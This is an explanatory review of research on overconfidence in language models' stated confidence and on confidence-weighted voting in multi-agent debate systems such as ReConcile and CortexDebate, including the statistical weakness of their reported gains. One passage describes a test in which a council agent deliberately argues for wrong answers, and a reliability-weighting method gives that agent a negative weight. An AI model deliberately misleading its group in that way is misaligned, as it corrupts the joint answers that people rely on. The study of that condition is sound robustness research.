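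Penalizing confident errors during training has a limited effect on overconfidence when a model rarely states low confidence to begin with. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at high values much as right ones did. Reinforcement learning can only adjust outputs that a model produces, and Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model states a confidence value limits how much training can adjust it. A model that almost never states 0.2 therefore learns very slowly that 0.2 would have earned a higher reward.

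Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so a wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence earns −0.90 and one given with 0.2 confidence earns −0.04. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Whose answer it is

A chat model reads a conversation as turns, each labeled as the user's or its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence. They showed a model a question and an answer, with the answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

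All six open models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". ECE rose by 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. The difference in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. In a smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. The pattern also held on mathematics problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without answer options.

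Exactly one of the four options in an MMLU question is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options were labelled as the model's, and between 135% and 243% when they were labelled as the user's. Labelling the options as the user's therefore reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

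The result is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. In the main experiment the researchers supplied every option, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. The wording also changed with the label, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the effect.

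In Kaddour's software repair study, a separate copy of the model reviewed each finished patch and was still far too confident, so the overconfidence there cannot come mainly from agents judging their own work.

### Search and code

Tools can raise or lower an agent's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three set-ups: answering without tools, using a tool because the prompt said it could, and using a tool after reinforcement learning to do so. The tool was web-style search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's mean stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so the ideal value is close to zero.

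| | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code: MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. The differences between the model without tools and the trained one are statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues attribute them to the feedback each tool gives. A program with a mistake often crashes, which is a clear sign of a problem. A search nearly always returns some text, which often shares words with the question even when it doesn't answer it.

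This explanation is plausible, but the pilot never tried search and code on the same questions, so the gap could come from the difference between factual questions and mathematics rather than from the tools. The model's confidence in its wrong mathematics answers also started at 97%, which left little room for it to rise. "Restrained" is relative too, since after training with code the model was still about 88% confident in answers that were all wrong. A cleaner test would give one agent both tools on the same tasks and vary only whether errors were visible.

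The code results also complicate the training explanation. Neither training run in the pilot rewarded calibration, yet confidence on wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. The feedback an agent gets while working can apparently outweigh any effect that reinforcement learning itself has on confidence. This fits with Kaddour's study, where confidence fell during the repair runs as agents ran code and saw errors.

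### Commitment and a growing record

An agent that has spent thirty steps on one approach might defend that approach when asked about its progress. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found overconfidence in five models on five benchmarks, and suggests that this happens because an agent that has committed to an action tends to "justify rather than critique it". It also quotes a survey by Oh and colleagues, who write that a growing context makes stated confidence "increasingly inflated and unreliable".

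The justification account is an interpretation of the study's results, and the study did not test it. A test would have to hold the work constant and vary only whether the agent had committed to it, for instance by asking the agent how confident it is in the same plan before and after choosing it.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* compares a prompting method that discarded each confidence estimate after the agent made it with one that kept the estimates and their explanations in the agent's history. If earlier confidence estimates inflated later ones, keeping them should have made calibration worse. With GPT-5.1, final-step expected calibration error on shopping tasks was 0.48 without the earlier estimates in the history and 0.26 with them, and on simulated websites it was 0.52 both ways. Some of the improvement on shopping tasks came from a higher success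 rate, which rose from 32% to 42%. Both agents still saw their own past reasoning and actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a long history.

Other results cast doubt on a general rule that confidence rises as context grows. Confidence fell during the repair runs, and *Last Step Matters* found that it rose in successful runs but fell in failed ones. The best support for the rule comes from the household agents of Yang and colleagues, which became more confident of final success after wrongly counting an action as progress. That looks more like a mistaken belief about the state of the task than a tendency to defend a choice. Better observations of the room would help correct such a belief, whereas an agent that is defending its plan needs a different reviewer.

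### Inside the model

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a language model that produce high stated confidence. They studied two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99. These models pass text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position.

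Researchers took questions a model had answered incorrectly, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and measured how the swap changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. For the main analysis, they kept the cases where this preference dropped sharply. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop.

A small part of the network produced most of the effect. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce more than 70% of it, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on the two datasets tested. The most important components were mainly MLP blocks in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

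To see whether these components respond to correctness, the researchers tried other replacements. Swapping in the right answer reduced the preference for high numbers by 8.5 units on their scale. A plausible wrong answer reduced it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.7. The components seem to raise confidence in the model's original answer rather than in correct answers. This is closer to a test of commitment than anything in the agent studies, although it involves a single answer and no course of action. It also suggests that the effect depends on more than whether an answer is labeled as the model's own, because the replacements appeared in the model's own turn and still received less confidence.

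The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. For another group of wrong answers, substituting the correct answer made the model more confident, and none of the ten most important components were the same. So the models do have some mechanisms that adjust confidence in the right direction, and the study describes the ones that don't.

Zhao and colleagues then edited the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. For each component, they computed the average difference in activity between the original and swapped conversations and subtracted a fraction of it. The table shows ECE before the edit and at the best edit strength they tried, and includes a follow-up on a 7-billion-parameter model.

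| | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | 0.626 → 0.109 | – |

These large improvements support the claim that the components cause much of the overconfidence. They are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers picked the best edit strength using the same questions they report. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the answers and scored on the other half, still beat the edits in all four comparisons, with an ECE between 0.008 and 0.036. An operator who has past results and only wants calibrated numbers has no reason to edit the network.

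The two 3B models studied are much smaller than the ones that run current agents, and nobody has shown that a frontier model has a similarly compact set of components. The task was also simple, with one short factual answer followed by one number. Both models had already been post-trained, so the study can't show whether post-training created these components or strengthened something already in the base model.

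### Which causes an output rule can offset

A recalibration rule works best when the cause of overconfidence raises stated confidence by a predictable amount. If post-training or the ownership label adds about 20 points to every estimate, a rule fitted to past results can subtract those points even if no one knows what added them.

The effect of tools is also predictable, but only if you know which tool the agent used. Suppose an agent states 0.9 confidence on every task but succeeds on 40% of its search tasks and 70% of its coding tasks. With equal numbers of each, a single correction rule would change 0.9 to 0.55, which is too high for search and too low for coding. Separate rules would give 0.4 for search and 0.7 for coding. They would also better rank tasks by how likely the agent is to succeed, because they use the type of tool, which the stated confidence doesn't reflect.

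No rule applied to the output can separate right answers from wrong ones if both receive the same number for the same kind of task. Training can cause this problem and then fail to fix it. When Wang and colleagues penalised confident errors, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few frequently used values. Strong edits to a network's components may cause a similar problem. On PopQA, strengthening the edit to Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the numbers had become less informative about individual answers.

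The ownership effect also contributes to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a cluster of wrong answers that models rated close to 0% when they came from the user but as high as 60% when they came from the model. A recalibration rule that uses only the stated confidence can't distinguish these answers from others rated 60%. Asking again with the answer in the user's turn can distinguish them, but this takes a second query.

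In the worst case, stated confidence is no guide to correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three students' exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. When DeepSeek V4 saw the answers without context, it averaged 88% confidence but got 23% of its matches right. Lee chose the three texts because they defy age stereotypes, so failures this complete may be rare on ordinary tasks.

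## How do hand-set rules adjust confidence among debating agents?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own to reach a joint answer. If they still disagree, the system can take a majority vote or a confidence-weighted vote, which adds up the stated confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Weighting should help if agents state higher confidence when they are more likely to be right.

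Overconfidence interferes with confidence-weighted voting. When all the agents state high confidence, their votes have nearly equal weight, and the result is almost always the same as a majority vote. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and none states a confidence below 0.8. If one disagrees with the other two, its side gets at most 1.0 and theirs gets at least 1.6, so the pair always wins. In general, one agent can outvote two only if its confidence is more than twice their average.

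The other problem is that models differ in how much confidence they usually state. A model that states 0.95 on nearly every question has more influence than one that states 0.6, whether or not it is right more often. In *CortexDebate*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this the "overconfidence dilemma", in which the most confident agents dominate and the group ignores useful information from the others.

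ReConcile and CortexDebate both adjust stated confidence with a short table of hand-chosen cut-points. ReConcile's table spreads high confidences apart, while CortexDebate's merges them.

### ReConcile

Sun and colleagues cite the rule in ReConcile, an earlier system, as the precedent for theirs. Chen and colleagues tested ReConcile mainly with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model first answers alone, explains its reasoning step by step, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Up to three rounds of discussion follow. In each round, every model receives the previous answers grouped by conclusion, with their explanations and confidences, and then gives a new answer, explanation and confidence.

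The prompts also contain examples meant to help the agents convince one another. For each agent, the researchers found four questions that it first got wrong but got right after reading a human explanation, and they showed those explanations to the other agents. Discussion stops early if all the agents agree.

After each round, the system takes a confidence-weighted vote, using a function f to adjust each agent's confidence p:

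team answer = the answer a that maximises Σ f(pᵢ), summed over the agents i that chose a

The function f is a step function:

| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 up to but not including 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 up to but not including 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

Raw confidences between 0.8 and 1.0 differ by at most 25%, but their weights differ by up to a factor of two. The rule affects only the vote. During the discussion, agents see one another's original numbers, so a confident agent can still sway the others.

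Chen and colleagues used a hand-written table, which requires no labelled examples. They considered fitting a curve with Platt scaling but decided against it, because that would require many labelled examples and they designed ReConcile to work with only a few.

They also report that the rule lowers ECE, but its outputs make more sense as voting weights than as probabilities. If an agent answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with a confidence of 0.7, the rule outputs 0.3. A 0.3 probability of "yes" would mean that "no" was more likely, but the system still counts it in favour of "yes".

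The evidence that the weights improve accuracy is weak. On 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time and a majority vote 77.1%, a difference of about two questions. Changing the weights moved accuracy by only a few points. Always taking the most confident agent's answer gave 74.7% accuracy, which suggests that this agent was often wrong when the other two disagreed with it.

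In another comparison, Chen and colleagues removed confidence from both the discussion and the vote, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7%. Replacing the three different models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered it to 72.2%. Using different models therefore improved accuracy much more than using their confidence did.

Weights can change the result only while the agents disagree. Chen and colleagues report third-round accuracy of 78.7% for the team and about 77% for each member, so some disagreement must have remained in at least some runs. This contradicts their statement that the agents had reached consensus on every question by that round.

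### A worked vote

Suppose one agent answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.95 and two answer "no" with a confidence of 0.7 each.

| Voting method | Total for yes | Total for no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | No |
| Raw confidence | 0.95 | 1.4 | No |
| ReConcile's rule | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Log-odds | 2.94 | 1.69 | Yes |

ReConcile's rule reverses the result because it lowers 0.7 to 0.3 but 0.95 only to 0.8. An agent at 0.95 then outvotes any two agents below 0.8. This is good if the confident agent is much more reliable. If it just tends to state high numbers, the rule makes the domination problem worse, since the pair would have won on raw confidence.

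The last row uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For a confidence of 0.95, this is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. For 0.7, it is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, so the two "no" votes total 1.69.

These weights follow from the probability of the votes under each answer, assuming that the stated confidences are accurate and the agents make mistakes independently. If the right answer is "yes", these three votes have a probability of 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. If it is "no", the probability is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The votes are about 3.5 times as likely if the answer is "yes", so if both answers were equally likely before the vote, "yes" now has a probability of 0.78. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a weighted vote gives the same result as the full calculation.

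Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, trace this method to Nitzan and Paroush's 1982 work on committee decisions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove a version for language models. If the models' answers are independent given the right answer, and their accuracies are known, no other way of combining the answers is right more often. When all the models are equally accurate, a majority vote is best.

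Their proof also covers questions with more than two options. For K options and an accuracy of x, the weight is ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)), if wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. With four options, the vote in the worked example becomes 4.04 to 3.89, nearly a tie. Two agents that make independent mistakes are less likely to pick the same wrong answer when there are more wrong answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

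In the two-option example, ReConcile's rule nearly matches the result of adding log-odds. If two agents disagree with a third whose confidence is 0.95, adding log-odds produces a tie when each of the two is at about 0.81. Under ReConcile's rule, the two outvote the third once both reach 0.8.

The two methods differ more at the ends of the scale. Log-odds weighting gives infinite weight to an agent that states a confidence of 1.0, so a single agent claiming certainty decides the vote. ReConcile gives that agent only ten times the weight of the least confident agent. Below 0.5, log-odds weights are negative, so on a yes-or-no question a very doubtful "yes" counts as evidence for "no", whereas ReConcile always counts it as weak support for "yes".

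### When the confidences are wrong or the errors are shared

The proof by Ai and colleagues uses each model's true accuracy, not the confidence it states. Using stated confidence instead can change which answer wins. Suppose agents that state 0.95 are right 65% of the time and agents that state 0.7 are right 60% of the time. The correct weights are then 0.62 for the "yes" agent, which stated 0.95, and 0.41 for each of the two "no" agents, which stated 0.7. The "no" agents have a combined weight of 0.81, so "no" should win, but ReConcile's rule and log-odds based on stated confidence both choose "yes".

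Log-odds weighting also magnifies overconfidence near the top of the scale. An agent that states 0.99 gets a weight of 4.60. If it is right only 70% of the time, its weight should be 0.85, less than a fifth of that. ReConcile limits this error by capping each agent's weight, which is a good reason to prefer it to log-odds when confidence is unreliable.

The independence assumption also fails, because agents often make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent says "yes" at 0.9 and three say "no" at 0.7, and all four confidences are accurate. The log-odds totals are 2.20 for "yes" and 2.54 for "no", so "no" wins. But if the three "no" agents are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they provide only one agent's worth of evidence, so their total should be 0.85 and "yes" should win. Calibrating each agent perfectly would not fix this, because the error comes from counting the same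 evidence three times.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent agents a group is worth. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to language models:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that on hard multiple-choice questions, debating copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B had a ceiling of about 1.2 effective agents, even with 30 copies. Mixing three model families raised the ceiling to about 1.9. These figures measure the diversity of the agents' answers, which on multiple-choice questions closely matches how independent their mistakes are.

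Debate can increase the correlation between agents. In the same study, agreement between agents on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 0.51 before discussion to 0.78 after it. The final votes are therefore less independent than the first answers, and adding up their log-odds makes the result look more certain than it is.

Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't make their errors independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One acted as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. Across six sets of claims, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The pooled correlations for all three pairs average 0.67, which makes the panel equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents.

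Different models share mistakes as well. Stan and Napoletano tested a council of three models from different developers, which judged true-or-false claims correctly about 74%, 68% and 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, the models would have been wrong in about 7% of the cases where all three agreed, but they were wrong in 18%. Some claims are probably hard for every model, and a vote can't correct a mistake that all the agents make.

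### CortexDebate

CortexDebate uses adjusted confidence to decide which agents read one another's answers. In many debate systems, every agent reads every other agent's answer, so the prompts get very long. In CortexDebate, each agent reads only the answers predicted to help it. Sun and colleagues ran it with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Typhoon, Llama and Gemma families.

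The rule sets any initial confidence of 0.8 or higher to 0.8 and lowers values between 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.6. It leaves values from 0.3 to 0.6 unchanged and raises anything lower to 0.3.

| Stated confidence | ReConcile's output | CortexDebate's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The adjusted number then enters a score for each possible debating partner. The score adapts a formula that the consulting firm McKinsey developed for judging how far to trust a person:

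partner score = credibility × reliability × intimacy / self-orientation

Credibility is an estimate of the model's ability from its size and the amount of its training data. Reliability is the average confidence the agent has stated so far on the current question, and does not measure past accuracy. Intimacy measures how much the two agents' answers have differed, because Sun and colleagues expect an agent to learn more from a different view. Self-orientation counts the opportunities to debate that the partner has not taken, so agents that have participated more get higher scores. As printed, this term is zero in the first round, before any debate, so any implementation needs a special case to avoid dividing by zero.

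Each agent reads the answers of the partners whose scores are at least average. Suppose an agent has two partners with equal credibility and self-orientation. Partner A states a confidence of 0.99 and has an intimacy of 0.30, while partner B states 0.80 and has an intimacy of 0.35. With raw confidence, the product of confidence and intimacy is 0.297 for A and 0.280 for B, so the agent reads only A's answer. The cap lowers A's confidence to 0.80 and its product to 0.240, so the agent reads only B's answer.

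The published rule adjusts only an agent's initial confidence, so the cap weakens as later, unadjusted scores enter the average. An agent that states 1.0 every time has a reliability of 0.8 in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.93 in the third. Applying the rule in every round would keep its reliability at 0.8.

CortexDebate ends with a plain majority vote, and the researchers count the result as wrong if every agent gives a different answer. Confidence therefore affects the final answer only by changing which arguments the agents read.

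CortexDebate was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than the methods Sun and colleagues compared it with, and it shortened the agents' inputs by up to 71%. These results are for the whole system, which also selects partners by size, difference and participation, so they do not show how much the confidence rule contributed.

ReConcile's rule is useful if an agent that states 0.95 is much more likely to be right than one that states 0.85, whereas CortexDebate's rule is useful if the difference between those scores is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues justify CortexDebate's rule by citing ReConcile as earlier evidence that such recalibration is effective. But ReConcile's results can't support a rule that removes the distinctions ReConcile was designed to exaggerate.

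Ji's results favour CortexDebate's assumption, at least for those agents. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those between 0.9 and 1.0 were right only about 58%. ReConcile's rule would give the first group a weight of 0.3 and most of the second group 0.8, even though the second group was less accurate. If one agent at 0.95 disagreed with two at 0.65, the single agent's answer would win by 0.8 to 0.6 under this rule. If the weights were instead log-odds based on the observed accuracies, the pair's answer would win by 1.06 to 0.32. Even if the pair always made the same mistakes, their answer would win by 0.53 to 0.32.

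CortexDebate's rule would do less harm, with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6, but it would still rank the groups in the wrong order.

### Do confidence-weighted votes help?

Recent tests of confidence-weighted voting have had conflicting results. In their October study, Stan and Napoletano ran their council on 1,500 true-or-false claims, three times each. Weighting votes by raw stated confidence did not improve accuracy, which was 73.2%, compared with 73.4% for a majority vote. The council also remained overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 0.83 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.117.

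Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a clear gain in a small test published in August in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked one model, GPT-4.1 nano, each question 16 times and combined the answers. In one version, the model described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and its answer got a weight of 3, 2 or 1. In another, it gave each answer a score from 0 to 10, which was the answer's weight.

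| | Voters | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ReConcile's rule | 3 models after discussion | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Stan and Napoletano, raw confidence | 3 models | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three phrases | 16 answers from 1 model | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, scores from 0 to 10 | 16 answers from 1 model | 73.1% | 78.3% |

The number of votes could explain much of the disagreement. With an average confidence of 0.83, a lone dissenter in a council of three should almost never outweigh the other two, so the weighted and unweighted votes were bound to give nearly the same results. The council study therefore shows that raw confidence has little effect in small groups, but it doesn't show that a steeper rule such as ReConcile's would fail.

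With 16 votes, small differences in confidence can decide a close result. If nine votes for A have confidence scores of 7 each and seven votes for B have scores of 10 each, A gets 63 points and B gets 70, so the minority wins. To win a nine-to-seven split, the minority's average score has to be only about 29% higher than the majority's, whereas in a two-to-one split it has to be more than twice as high.

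The spread of the numbers also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is higher when a model uses more of the available values more evenly. The entropy was 0.44 for the three phrases and 1.69 for the scores from 0 to 10, and the scores also produced the larger gain. If nearly every answer gets the same phrase, the weights barely distinguish between answers. A wider spread helps only if better answers tend to get higher scores, which a hand-set rule cannot ensure.

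Using a single model may have helped too. A score of 9 probably means much the same each time one model gives it, whereas two models that both state 0.9 can have very different success rates. A shared rule such as ReConcile's doesn't correct for this difference. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a mixed group, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from using one model.

Their comparison may also be flawed because the majority vote used answers from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the three methods combined different sets of answers. Asking for confidence might have changed the answers. In the main study, removing the confidence question did not change accuracy, but that check used other models. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as an illustration and recommend checking stated confidence on separate examples of the same task before using it as a weight.

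Ji's August study measured whether confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though it did not use confidence in its vote. AUROC was 0.535 before the agents read one another's arguments and 0.606 afterwards. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with correctness. Weighting votes by such uninformative scores would probably add more noise than accuracy, especially with a rule that exaggerates differences among the highest scores.

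Bertalanič and Fortuna reach a related conclusion by studying team size. Once a team has reached its ceiling, they treat different methods of combining answers as interchangeable, along with different numbers of rounds and of other agents each agent reads. On their hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already about 0.97 before any discussion. When nearly all the agents give the same answer, no reasonable set of positive weights will change the result, whether that answer is right or wrong.

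Weighting agents by past accuracy has worked better than weighting them by stated confidence. Stan and Napoletano used a small set of labelled claims to estimate each council member's reliability, then weighted that member's votes, objections and concessions by the estimate. Accuracy rose to 75.1%, a gain of 1.7 points over majority voting (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4), and ECE fell to 0.016. The method ignores stated confidence, so an agent cannot gain influence by claiming to be certain.

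This approach helped much more when one of the three agents was deliberately arguing for wrong answers. Majority voting fell to 57.3%, while the method based on past accuracy rose to 79.4%. It gave the hostile agent a negative weight, so the agent's support for an answer counted against that answer. ReConcile's and CortexDebate's rules can't do this because their outputs are always positive. However, the method depends on the agent having been hostile in the labelled examples too.

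About 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, which weakens the case for avoiding labels. ReConcile already needs some labelled questions to find the explanations that correct each agent's mistakes. But estimating one reliability per agent takes less data than fitting a confidence curve, so this result does not show that 25 examples would have been enough for Platt scaling.

It is less clear whether the models' rate of agreement can replace labels for estimating their accuracy. Ai and colleagues report that their methods based on agreement consistently beat majority voting. Stan and Napoletano tried an older method based on the same idea, and it was right only 65.9% of the time, well below their majority vote. With three models and two possible answers, agreement alone may not show which models are reliable, because two models agree whether they are both right or both wrong.

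Even with labels, combining models helped only a little when none of them was hostile. The council was right 75.1% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 74.4% achieved by following its best member, chosen from the labelled examples.

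## How much do results depend on the cut-points?

Nearby values for the numbers in ReConcile's and CortexDebate's rules would have looked just as reasonable. If accuracy depended heavily on the exact numbers, anyone using a rule on a new task would have to retune it. Both research teams tried alternatives. Chen and colleagues present their ReConcile results as evidence of robustness, and Sun and colleagues conclude that CortexDebate is "generally insensitive to different threshold configurations". Neither test is large enough to show that a rule is robust, and a rule can also look robust because it rarely changes anything.

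### The two published tests

Chen and colleagues kept ReConcile's cut-points and changed only the voting weights. The table lists each set of weights from the weight for a confidence of 1.0 down to the weight for 0.6 or lower. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Voting weights | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 (published rule) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
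| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Raw confidence | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote | 0.76 | 0.83 |

This test kept the cut-points fixed at 0.8 and 0.9, so it can't show whether those are good values. The published rule beat raw confidence by 0.01 on each dataset, or one question in 100. Of the eight results from the other four sets of weights, one was better than raw confidence, two were equal to it and five were worse.

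Sun and colleagues tested CortexDebate with different cut-points. They averaged the scores over eight datasets of 100 questions each, with three runs per question. The rule's outputs are its cut-points (a confidence of 0.8 or more becomes 0.8), so each change to the cut-points also changed the outputs. The last column shows how this affects the ratio of the adjusted value for an initial confidence of 0.85 to that for 0.7, assuming each setting has the same form as the published rule.

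| Cut-points | Average score | 0.85 relative to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 68.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 68.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 69.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 69.15 | 1.33 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 68.84 | 1.60 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 68.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 (published rule) | 69.41 | 1.33 |

Some settings give the more confident agent much more weight, while others give the agents equal weight. If one setting scores better than another, the table can't show whether the position of the cut-point or the size of the output caused the difference.

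### Are the gains larger than chance?

CortexDebate's rule raised the average by 0.79 points, or roughly six questions in 800. That is about half the standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from its true value because of the particular questions in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for right-or-wrong answers as √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions). With an accuracy of 0.69 on 800 questions, it is about 1.6 points. With ReConcile's 100 questions per dataset, it is about 4 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, put the 95% margin for 100 questions at up to 9.8 points either way, compared with 3.0 for 1,017 questions.

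These figures describe a single score, but both teams compared versions of a system on the same questions. If one class scores 50% on last year's exam and another scores 60% on this year's, the second exam may have been easier. If both classes took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the ten-point difference, which is then better evidence that the second class is stronger. Wang (2025) uses this example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* to argue for paired tests, which compare results question by question.

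A paired test compares the number of questions that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. If CortexDebate's rule corrected six answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. If it corrected 23 and spoiled 17, the net gain would still be six, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 43% of the time. Sun and colleagues report only the averages, which fit either case.

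ReConcile's gain is too small for this to matter. When the net gain is one question, only one more answer changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so a paired test on those questions could not distinguish the gain from chance.

Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the runs reduces only prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, the scores don't reliably show that the second is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

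For ReConcile, the gain over raw confidence is smaller than even the prediction noise, which is the variation between runs on the same questions. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment at least three times, and accuracy under the published rule had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on StrategyQA and 2.2 on GSM8K. They also report majority-vote accuracy on StrategyQA as 77.1% in one comparison and 76% in another, a difference about as large as the gain.

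CortexDebate's runs varied less. On MMLU-Pro, LongBench and SQuAD, three of its eight datasets, the reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about half a point to one point. If the others were similar, rerunning two equally good settings would typically give overall averages about 0.25 points apart, so the 0.79-point gain would probably reappear on the same 800 questions. Variation between runs doesn't show whether the gain would appear on 800 new questions, which is what matters to anyone adopting the rule.

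### Choosing the setting on the scored questions

Chen and colleagues chose their weights by comparing the sets in the first table, and the best set's scores match their main results on the same 100 questions per dataset. Sun and colleagues also report their best setting as the main result. Choosing a setting this way inflates its score, because the highest score is partly due to luck on those questions. If six settings were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

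CortexDebate's six settings average 69.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The published rule is the best of the six, at 0.39 points above that average. If the settings differed only by chance, the best would still be about 0.3 points above it. The published rule gains 0.79 points over using no rule, while the average gain across all six settings is 0.40 points, or about three questions in 800.

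ReConcile shows no gain under the same calculation. Its five sets of weights average 0.78 on StrategyQA, the same as raw confidence, and 0.834 on GSM8K, slightly below raw confidence.

All six CortexDebate settings beat having no rule, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the six comparisons share one baseline. A baseline that scored low by chance would make every setting look good. If all seven versions were equally accurate, the one without a rule would still come last one time in seven.

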